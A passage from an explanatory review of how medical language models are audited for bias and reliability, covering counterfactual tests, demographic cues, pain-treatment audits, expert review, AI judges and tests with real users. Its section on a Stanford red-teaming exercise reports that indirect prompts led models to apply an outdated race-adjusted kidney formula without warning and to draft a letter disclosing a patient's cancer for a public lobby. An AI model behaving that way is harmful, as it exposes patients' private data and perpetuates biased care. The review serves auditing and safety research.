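The answers differ in 200 pairs. In 120 of them the model would admit only the woman, and in 80 only the man. The McNemar test ignores pairs with matching answers and checks whether the rest split like tosses of a fair coin. In 200 tosses, a split at least this uneven happens about 0.6% of the time, so this result would be good evidence of an effect. Real results vary around these expected numbers, and an audit of this size would detect the effect nearly four times in five.

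The McNemar test needs only one run per version and no separate estimate of the noise floor. To measure the effect on one patient, though, the auditor would have to run both versions of that case many times. DeepSeek's chest pain result in *EQUITRIAGE* is persuasive because nearly all the flips went against women.

The test can miss bias that runs in opposite directions in different cases. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, when every case shifted ten points in the same direction, the test detected the shift in 44% of audits with 100 cases and 94% of audits with 300. (Most of the simulated cases were fairly clear-cut, so there was less noise than in the example above.) When half the cases shifted upwards and half downwards, the detection rate with 300 cases was only 5%, about what chance alone would produce. Real models can show this pattern too. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini 3 Flash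 leaned in opposite directions for younger and older women. An auditor who expects such a pattern should test the age groups separately.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running both versions repeatedly in random order, so that a change to the model halfway through the test affects both. Auditors should then report each decision separately, next to the floors for both versions. In the team's pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but rerunning the original description changed 5. The two versions should also be identical apart from the cue, which is easy to get wrong. The team later noticed that the pilot's original version had differently worded instructions at the prescribing step, which made part of the comparison invalid.

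### Different cues for the same group

Even with perfect statistics, an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion by relying on one cue to a user's race or gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers chose questions whose right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender.

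The researchers signalled race in four ways. Some prompts included a label such as "User is a Black male", and others included a first name from one of three published lists. A third set followed an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group being signalled. For the fourth, the researchers translated the question itself into African American English.

For each model and topic, Tonneau and colleagues checked whether each cue suggested that the model favoured Black users, white users or neither. A single cue led to a different conclusion from the most common one in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. For medical advice from GPT-5.2, only three of the eight cues supported the most common conclusion. GPT-5.2 advised Black users to see a doctor from 0.7% less often to 7.7% more often than white users, depending on the cue.

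These figures count a cue that showed no difference as disagreeing with one that showed a small difference, so they don't mean that a third of single-cue audits would get the direction of bias backwards. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues did point in opposite directions, and the gap between them was too large to be due to chance.

Some cues signal race only weakly to a model. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a label but only 10% of the time from dialect. With names, the figure ranged from 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names. If an audit that uses names finds no bias, the model may not have connected the names with race.

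Cues also change the prompt in other ways. An earlier conversation can add hundreds of words, and dialect changes the grammar of the question. OLMo 2 never identified a Black user from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It was apparently reacting to the language itself, and that reaction could still put people who write that way at a disadvantage. The comparison was with standard English, which people of every race use, so it measures the effect of dialect more directly than the effect of race.

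Tonneau and colleagues advise auditors to use several realistic cues and report the result for each one, because an average could hide opposite effects. Which cues are realistic depends on the product. For a tool that summarises hospital records, they will mostly be names, pronouns and labels, whereas the input to a public chatbot also includes its users' writing style and earlier questions.

### The answers a model may choose from

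An audit can detect differences in how a model treats patients only if the model's possible answers allow for them. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) shows how questions about opioids, a class of strong painkillers, can fail to do this. The study used ten cases of pain after surgery from Q-Pain, a public set of test cases that clinicians wrote to study bias in pain treatment. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two genders.

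The first question in Q-Pain is whether the doctor should prescribe the drug. In 2021, GPT-3 assigned a probability of 26.6% to refusal for Black women and 24.8% for white men. All four newer models that Roy and colleagues tested answered yes almost every time. An auditor who asked only this question would find no bias in the newer models, even if they were biased, because their answers hardly vary between patients.

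Q-Pain then asks whether the supply should last one week or four. Its clinical expert chose one week in all ten cases. Roy and colleagues repeated the question for the same cases with two more options, a two-week supply and "none of the above". The table shows how often each model chose one week.

| Model | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 58.8% |
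| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% |

Some fall in agreement is unsurprising, since two more options give a model two more answers that differ from the expert's. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini had chosen one week every time and now chose something else in a third of cases, although nothing about the patients had changed. When the software added passages from clinical guidelines to the prompt, the average fall shrank from 21 percentage points to 14, but GPT-4o-mini's fall grew to 40.

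The extra options did not clearly affect one group more than another. GPT-4.1-mini raised the dose for 40% of white patients and 30% of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. With 20 prompts per group, that gap could easily be due to chance. In a larger test that added details such as mental illness or previous opioid use, only Llama 3.1 without the guidelines showed significant differences between groups.

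Roy and colleagues used ten cases, ran each prompt once and always listed the options in the same order, so they could not estimate the instability floor or fully separate the effect of being the middle option from the effect of being a two-week supply. When they changed the middle option to three weeks in the larger test, models chose it 7.2 percentage points less often on average, so its length mattered to some extent. Auditors should at least try a second set of options before concluding that a model treats patients alike.

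### An audit of pain treatment

Clinicians often undertreat pain in Black patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November 2026, Roy and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They cite a meta-analysis that found Black patients with acute pain in US emergency departments were almost 40% less likely than white patients to get any painkiller.

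The auditors used 50 cases from Q-Pain and six emergency or post-operative cases of their own. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, once with an explicit label and once with only a name (and, in the Q-Pain cases, pronouns) to signal identity. The auditors compared the answers for every identity with those for a white man in the same case. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen. The models gave 58,080 answers, rating the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choosing either whether to give an opioid or how strong a painkiller to use.

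A pilot exposed a flaw in the auditors' own cases that could have hidden bias. The first version included the patient's pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of answers. Because a model that copies the rating isn't assessing pain, the auditors replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

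In the auditors' cases, two names represented each group. Gemma 3 12B gave Greg Baker, one of the two white men, an average pain rating of 7.67, the lowest of all 16 names. It gave the other white man, Todd Walsh, 7.77, and the remaining names between 7.73 and 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, Gemma would have appeared to rate every other group's pain higher than a white man's, but using only Todd Walsh would have almost removed the difference. The auditors did not formally test the gap between the two men, and it is only about a tenth of a point, so it may be chance. Either way, like the name swaps in *EQUITRIAGE*, it points to the danger of relying on one name per group. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, lists with 50 names per group gave almost identical patterns of answers even though few names overlapped, probably because the effects of individual names averaged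 out.

Where possible, the auditors also gave both versions of a case the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. On the Q-Pain cases with labels, Ministral 3 14B changed its pain rating in about 50% of repeated runs with different seeds, but in only 10% of pairs where the identity changed and the seed stayed the same. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that changing the patient's identity made the model more consistent. When the seeds differed in both comparisons, both rates were about 50%. Fixing the seed made no difference for half of the 22 configurations that accepted one, so auditors need to check that it works.

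If a model gives an unusual answer to one case of back pain, it will mostly give similar answers when the case is run five times, so the five answers aren't independent evidence. For the full panel of models, the auditors therefore averaged the differences within each case and compared the averages across cases. If identity has no effect, each average is as likely to be positive as negative, which makes 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns for six cases. The most extreme result, with all six averages in the same direction, has a 2/64 chance of occurring, or about 3%. That is too high to be statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of seven identities with the white man, so the evidence on group differences comes mainly from the 50 Q-Pain cases.

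The audit made 1,386 comparisons. If identity had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 69 false findings. Many comparisons used the same answers about the white man, so they were not independent and 69 is only a rough guide. The audit found 25 differences that passed the threshold. None remained significant after the study-wide correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among all those reported.

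Six differences survived a weaker correction, which covered only the seven comparisons for one configuration, outcome and type of cue. All six favoured Black patients, who got a slightly higher pain rating or more offers of an opioid than the white man. They came from five of the 102 sets of seven comparisons on the Q-Pain cases. This correction allows up to a 5% chance of a false finding in each set, so luck alone could produce false findings in about five sets. Still, the shared direction of the six differences is a reason not to dismiss them entirely. With explicit labels, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher on average, though typically by only 0.03 points.

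### How much bias the pain audit could have missed

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the audit was too small to detect a difference. The auditors therefore also tested for equivalence, as the British Columbia Cancer Registry did when it compared its model with experts. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter point of zero, even after allowing for uncertainty. Patients with chronic pain usually need a change of about two points to notice a real improvement, so the audit comes close to ruling out a meaningful difference in these models' ratings of these cases.

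The bounds on opioid decisions are looser. The auditors could rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often an opioid was offered for 229 of 238 comparisons, but could rule out a difference of more than five points for only 170. In their own six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 points. A ten-point gap in who gets strong pain relief would be serious, so the audit is much weaker evidence of equal treatment on opioids. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so another group could have been offered one only slightly more often.

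The choice of configuration had much larger effects than the patient's identity. On the Q-Pain cases with labels, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer, it recommended the high dose 16 to 19 percentage points less often. The auditors also ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and a less compressed copy online. The online copy recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often, although its pain ratings were nearly the same. The copies used different serving software and prompt formats, so the compression may not be the cause. A hospital that changes its supplier could therefore change the treatment patients get, even if it keeps the same model.

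The auditors did not register their plan in advance, and they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first results. Researchers who do this can, even unintentionally, pick the analysis that gives the neatest result. The risk is smaller than usual here because the main finding is that there was almost no effect, and the auditors published every answer so that others can repeat the analysis.

The narrow task is a bigger limit. The models read one short, tidy case and replied in a fixed format, with at most a sentence of explanation, which nobody analysed. The expert's answer in every Q-Pain case was to give a low dose of an opioid, so those cases can't show whether a model wrongly gives opioids to some groups when it should refuse. The three proprietary models were small, inexpensive and well behind the leading models at the time. The auditors drafted the six extra cases with Claude, and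 no clinician reviewed them.

### Why audits can disagree and both be right

The pain audit found almost no effect of race or sex, whereas many audits in the previous section reported bias. Most of these results are compatible because the auditors changed different things. The strongest effects in the UT Southwestern audit and in the experiment by Huang and colleagues came from a patient's history and stigmatising wording, which the pain audit did not test.

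An audit's result can also depend on how ambiguous its cases are. In the eating disorder study by McCalla and colleagues, ambiguity let race sway the diagnoses. The pain audit had little of that ambiguity. The medical facts of the case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each configuration's ratings of the Q-Pain patients, so more ambiguous cases might have given a different result.

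Some disagreement comes from the models' age. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences between groups on Q-Pain, while the 2026 models showed almost none on the same cases. The pain audit suggests that training models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers may have removed the most obvious bias, but it did not test that explanation.

Newer models can still show bias in other tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that Chinese language models agreed more strongly with statements about pain treatment when the patient was male. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it was small, with average scores of 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women in one case. Agreeing with a statement about a patient is also a different task from rating the patient's pain, and a model could easily be biased in one but not the other.

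The pain audit is therefore good evidence that a short description of a Black or female patient does not by itself make these models rate pain lower. It is much weaker evidence about a hospital system that reads years of notes. To test such a system, an auditor would need to use its clinicians' real notes, in which a remark that the patient "insists" he is in pain may matter more than his race.

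## Expert review, adversarial questions and AI judges

Counterfactual audits work best when a program can compare a model's answers. When a chatbot writes several paragraphs of advice, people usually have to read the advice and score it against a rubric, a written set of criteria. Auditors also write adversarial questions, designed to expose faults, because ordinary questions mostly get acceptable answers.

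### EquityMedQA

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) published EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 adversarial test items, in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* and used it to test Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. Most of the researchers worked at Google, so this was largely a developer's audit of its own model. Med-PaLM 2 is long out of date, and the study is now useful mainly as evidence about expert review.

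The collection has seven sets:

| Set | Size | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 questions | People wrote openly adversarial questions, many with a prejudiced premise, typing errors or unfinished sentences |
| EHAI | 300 questions | The team worked from a list of possible harms to write apparently well-meant questions about health in the US |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 questions | People wrote questions aimed at faults they had seen in Med-PaLM 2's answers |
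| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 questions | Med-PaLM 2 wrote variations on 121 questions for which a physician had called its answer biased |
| TRINDS | 106 questions | The team invented patients with 52 tropical diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | People changed the identity, location or other context in eight basic questions |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Med-PaLM 2 did the same with 20 basic questions |

One FBRT-Manual question describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath even though the oxygen monitor keeps showing 98%. A good answer would mention that these monitors can overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin, so a model that ignored race would do badly. Two of the question sets target failures of Med-PaLM 2 and are probably harder for that model than for others, which makes them a poor basis for ranking it against a competitor.

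The rubric describes six kinds of bias. An answer may be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences or use stereotypes. It may also explain a group's poor health without mentioning causes outside its members' control, accept a prejudiced premise in the question, or give some people less help or information than others. Raters either scored a single answer, chose the less biased of two answers, or judged a pair of answers to questions that differed only in the identity or context they mentioned. For these pairs, they first said whether the ideal answers would differ.

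The raters were 11 physicians, nine specialists in health equity and 262 members of the US public. The equity specialists found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of its answers to 1,061 ordinary health questions. The adversarial questions drew out more bias, as intended, so the 12.6% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would get a biased answer.

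### How far the raters disagreed

All three groups rated answers to 238 questions, some ordinary and some adversarial. Pfohl and colleagues report very different results for each group:

| Raters | Ratings that reported bias | Answers that most raters called biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Health equity specialists | 22% | 8% |
| Members of the public | 43% | 21% |

Among the public, people aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and people over 65 in 22%. An auditor could therefore make the same model look much more or less biased by choosing different raters. The study can't show whether the public noticed problems that the experts overlooked or whether they reported bias whenever they lacked the medical knowledge to judge.

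Raters in the same group also disagreed, although one common statistic hides this. Any two physicians agreed about 87% of the time on whether an answer was biased. But physicians reported bias in only 7.8% of ratings, so two physicians who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 0.922² + 0.078² = 85.6% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters improve on chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is about

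(0.869 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856) = 0.09.

Randolph's kappa, which assumes chance alone would produce 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question, was 0.74 for the same ratings. Alpha was 0.12 for the equity specialists and 0.02 for the public.

Even careful raters can disagree. Pfohl and colleagues point out that physicians may look for biological explanations where equity specialists look for social ones. Still, low agreement makes a single rating weak evidence about an answer, and in most of the sets only one physician and one equity specialist rated each answer.

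The raters also missed known errors. The researchers gave Med-PaLM 2 the nine questions about race and biology that Omiye and colleagues had used in 2023, and five people from each expert group rated every answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, but only one physician and one equity specialist reported bias. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended outdated kidney function formulas that adjust for race. Fatigue may be part of the reason. Physicians typically spent about a minute on each item, and one rated 3,006 items.

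The experts did not reliably agree on when identity should matter. When they judged whether the ideal answers to a pair of questions should differ, agreement (alpha) was 0.28 among physicians and −0.07, no better than chance, among equity specialists. Without such agreement, an auditor can't tell which differences between free-text answers count as bias.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established correct answers to check the ratings against, and that their method may underreport bias. It also can't identify the cause of a bias or predict how a deployed system would affect patients' health.

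### Nursing care plans

Raters agree much better when their task is narrower. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, had GPT-4 write care plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse after failed attempts to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence to make 96 profiles, and generated 100 plans for each. Two researchers read all 9,600 plans and recorded which of eight themes each contained.

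Two experienced cardiology nurses then scored 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 for safety, completeness and how well they would work in practice. The nurses had a detailed manual and practised together first. Their agreement was between 0.76 and 0.81 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for close scores. All the plans dealt with one situation, which probably also raised agreement.

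Some of the differences in themes are easy to defend. Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 1.62 times as likely to mention family support as plans for those aged 30 to 49, and many older patients do need more help at home. The differences between men and women are harder to justify. Plans for women were 10% less likely to mention safety management, and the nurses scored them 0.34 points lower for safety. The two different methods agree, which is better evidence than either alone. However, if the nurses could tell the patient's sex from the plan, their expectations may have affected the scores.

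The two methods gave conflicting results for income. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, but the nurses scored them 0.33 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-income patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wrote shorter, more directive plans for poorer patients and that the nurses found these more focused, but the study did not test this explanation. The average score was 4.47 out of 5, so most of these differences are between good plans. The study also used a single scenario, so it can't show whether the pattern appears elsewhere.

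### The Stanford red-teaming exercise

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at Stanford University where 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical staff did this with ChatGPT. Each team included at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The teams wrote difficult prompts that a clinician might realistically use, and the organisers ruled out artificial instructions such as telling the model to act as a racist doctor.

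The event produced 376 prompts. The researchers ran them on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o, for a total of 1,504 answers. Six medical students reviewed the answers, with two checking each one and a third settling disagreements. They judged 303 answers (20.1%) inappropriate for one or more of four reasons: a risk to safety, a breach of privacy, a factual error or bias.

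| Model | Inappropriate answers | With factual errors | With bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 (26%) | 56 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 62 (16%) | 27 | 20 |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 (18%) | 32 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (20%) | 41 | 29 |

Since the participants were looking for faults, 20% is not an error rate for ordinary use. The fixed set of prompts is more useful for comparing versions. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately, 81 (29%) did not get an appropriate answer from at least one newer version, so a hospital can't assume that an upgrade keeps everything that worked before. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once and a failure by any newer version counted.

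Indirect requests exposed more faults than direct questions. When participants asked whether Black patients need a racial correction in kidney tests, the models usually gave a warning that the practice is outdated. When participants asked for a calculation with the biased formula, the models tended to give no warning. Similarly, the models responded that it was wrong to leave medical information in a public place, but they would draft a letter about a patient's brain cancer to be left in an office lobby. An audit that only asks direct questions could easily miss these faults.

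Clinicians also noticed bias in details that nobody had requested. When asked to write the medical history of an invented patient, one model gave a white patient a supportive family and a teaching job, but described a Black patient as divorced, living alone and on poor terms with relatives. A program that searched for offensive words would probably flag neither note.

### Can a language model find the bias that experts found?

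Reviewing more than a thousand answers by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using AI judges. A judge receives the question, the answer and usually a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a verdict. In *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, a paper for the 2026 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing, Ansari, Fanous and colleagues tested four judges on the Stanford answers. Their copy of the dataset had 1,146 answers from GPT-3.5 and the two versions of GPT-4, and the Stanford reviewers had labelled 72 of them as biased. A judge that always replied "not biased" would have been right 94% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance here.

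The table shows how the judges performed on GPT-4's answers when they first wrote a critique of each answer. The results combine five prompt styles.

| Judge | Biased answers found | Unbiased answers wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 10% | 13% |
| o1-mini | 34% | 7% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 11% | 23% |

Of GPT-4's 382 answers, 20 were labeled biased. At these rates, GPT-4o would find about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 38 others. False alarms would be a bigger problem where bias is rarer. If 1% of 10,000 answers were biased, GPT-4o would find 58 of the 100 biased answers and wrongly flag about 1,050 others, so only one flag in 19 would be correct.

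Ansari and colleagues conclude that smaller models can be a cheaper alternative to larger ones. In their main comparison on GPT-4's answers, 26% of o1-mini's flags were correct, compared with 20% of GPT-4o's. This is weak support for choosing a small judge, because the order reversed once the judges wrote critiques, and GPT-4o found far more of the bias. OpenAI also designed o1-mini to reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers also report no significant difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o when each judged answers from its own model family. But that test compared only correct flags with false alarms and ignored missed cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo found 23% of the biased answers from GPT-3.5, while GPT-4o found 58% of those from GPT-4.

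GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the style of prompt. When the researchers told it to work through the text in manageable parts, summarising and analysing as it went, it found every biased answer and 87% of its flags were correct. With the other four styles, including an instruction to think step by step, only 16% to 21% of its flags were correct. Such a large gain from one added phrase needs replication. The near-perfect agreement with the human labels is also surprising, because the reviewers sometimes needed a third person to settle the label. An auditor who changes a judge's prompt should at least validate the judge again.

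### Errors of newer AI judges

Judges based on newer models do better on some tasks, but their accuracy depends heavily on what they are judging. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with a physician on 500 medical answers. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.76 for confidently stated errors but only 0.44 for misread clinical clues and 0.42 for misused medical terms. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best judge matched clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Combining several judges' verdicts helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. This seems right, because a good average could hide a failure on the criterion that matters most for safety.

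AI judges' errors often have a pattern. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an AI judge looked for sensitive diagnoses in 300 generated texts. It missed none that a human reader had found, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. In 15 of those 19, the judge relied on symptoms alone. The researchers could then check symptom-only verdicts by hand instead of rereading everything. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that AI judges relied too much on similar wording to the reference answer and often missed errors of context, while medical experts paid more attention to clinically relevant mistakes.

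AI judges also differ in the kinds of errors they make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with scoring criteria. One judge tended to wrongly mark criteria as unmet, while Gemini erred about equally in both directions. A hospital that uses a judge on its live logs could therefore see its quality scores change when it switches judges, even if its product stays the same. None of the language models in the study ever used the option to say that it could not assess an answer.

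Errors are hardest to detect when the AI judge shares them with the model it is judging. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written text because both models have the same blind spot. Judges may also favour their own output, according to research cited in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). Using a judge from another company reduces these risks, but models from different companies may still have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

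An AI judge's errors can make a bias audit find a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of good answers to patients who write in dialect and 5% of good answers to everyone else. The audit would then find worse answers for the first group even if both groups got equally good ones. Auditors therefore need enough expert-labelled answers from each group to measure the judge's error rate for each group separately.

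### Combining the methods

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, argue that developers and hospitals should combine multiple-choice tests, AI judges and expert review. Multiple-choice tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they lack the complexity of real conversations, and the questions may have been in a model's training data. AI judges can score huge amounts of free text, but they tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers written in their own style. Expert review is the most realistic method but also the slowest, and according to the paper, two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more.

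The methods are meant to support each other. Experts label a sample of answers, and developers use the labels to check the AI judge, which then scores far more answers than the experts could read. The experts concentrate on difficult cases and red teaming. The mix of methods also depends on the main concern for each product, such as a missed warning sign in a symptom checker or an invented or missing fact in a tool that drafts discharge summaries.

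Most of the paper's authors work at Google, and the paper is a proposal with no experiment to show that combining the methods catches more faults than using each alone. Results from EquityMedQA and the Stanford dataset still support combining them, because experts and AI judges each missed many faults on their own. But adding methods helps less when they make the same errors, for example if experts and an AI judge both accepted the outdated kidney formulas.

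The same problem affects one of the paper's suggestions for saving time, letting several AI checks clear low-risk answers automatically and send only doubtful ones to clinicians. No clinician would see a harmful answer that the checks wrongly cleared. Clinicians should therefore also read a random sample of the cleared answers, and the sample has to be large if serious errors are rare. If an error affects one in 1,000 cleared answers, they would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

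## Tests of live products and trials with real users

Most published tests of medical LLMs have little in common with medical practice. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. The most common task, tested in 44.5% of studies, was showing medical knowledge, for example by answering licensing exam questions. Only 8.9% tested summarising and 3.3% tested conversation, although hospitals and the public use LLMs heavily for both.

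Later research is somewhat more realistic. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. The review was done with help from LLMs and may have defined real data differently from Bedi and colleagues, so the rise from 5% to 23% is only a rough estimate of the change. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies were prospective randomised trials, which give the best evidence of whether a tool helps. LLMs outperformed humans in 33% of direct comparisons, and the results depended strongly on how realistic the task was.

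Test results from before release can mislead a hospital. The test cases may not resemble the messages real patients write, and real users may get less out of the system than researchers do. The product may also be configured differently from the one tested, and the developer may update it later.

### How patients write

Test vignettes usually lack the spelling mistakes, panic and capital letters found in patients' messages. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether these features change the advice patients get. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's sex was medically relevant.

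The researchers made nine altered versions of each case. Simple programs added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in capitals or lower case. For the other versions, an LLM rewrote the message in an uncertain or dramatic tone, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered every version. Another LLM recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

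The researchers also reran the original messages to measure how much the answers varied when the message stayed the same (the instability floor). The table shows results for the advice to manage at home, in percentage points above that floor.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
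| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so a drop in other errors must have offset the rise in these errors. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have missed the loss of care.

After most of the changes, the models were more likely to wrongly stop recommending a visit to a clinician if the patient was female. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. This is weaker evidence of bias than a counterfactual audit would give, because the men and women in the data were different people with different complaints. The researchers also used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers, but no such patients took part, and their real messages probably differ in other ways too.

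In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave original and altered cases to ten doctors and five models. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 91.7% of the time. When cases were altered to have a dramatic tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate model on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points, so a hospital can't infer a model's stability from its accuracy.

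Rewriting a message might change its medical content as well as its tone. To check this, the researchers looked only at cases where the doctors' majority verdict was the same for both versions. Averaged over four kinds of change, accuracy still fell by 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but by only 3.6 for GPT-4o. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers had selected cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same, so this doesn't show that doctors are more consistent than the models.

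The two studies differ on the direction of the errors. In the 2025 study, altering the messages tended to make the models recommend less care. In the 2026 study, the models mostly recommended too much care, and altering the messages often increased this tendency. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will err toward caution when a message is badly written.

A better test before release could close most of this gap. Hospitals already hold many messages from their patients and could test a system on a random sample of them, with spelling mistakes left in. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) proposes running high-risk tools, such as triage chatbots, in the background on local patients before launch, without using their answers for care. Some of the gap would remain if people write differently to a chatbot than to their doctor.

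### What people do with a capable chatbot

The largest known drop in accuracy between testing and use comes from a randomised study at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026). Members of the public judged medical scenarios, some with an LLM and others with any resources they liked. According to Mourão and Juliasse's summary, the LLMs alone identified correct conditions in 1,708 of 1,800 answers (94.9%). People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of their responses, no better than the other group.

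The study first appeared in 2025, so its models are now old. But a more accurate model would not necessarily do better, because these models could already give the right answer in nearly every case. Information must have been lost in the exchange between the user and the model. Someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the decisive one, or may get the right suggestion and overlook it among several others. The two scores can't show how much each problem contributed.

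Recruiting people is slow, so developers may prefer to have another LLM play the patient. Gourabathina and colleagues did this with 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases. Changing the text made the models' diagnoses about 7 points less accurate in both conversations and single messages. Such simulations are useful for comparing models, but they can predict how the public will fare only if their results match those of real people on the same task. An LLM playing a patient may mention facts that a worried person would forget.

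Many tests avoid the problem by putting every relevant fact into one message. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases and messages with a median length of 564 words. The chatbots, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. Of all their errors, 97% were overly cautious. The chatbots did well with complete accounts, but the test does not show whether they would ask the right questions of someone who wrote two lines.

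A trial with real people could close much of this gap before release, unlike testing the software alone or running it in the background, where nobody would read the answers. Even a trial like the Oxford one has limits, because its participants judged invented scenarios. They weren't in pain and didn't have to decide whether they could afford to see a doctor.

### AI-written notes and replies

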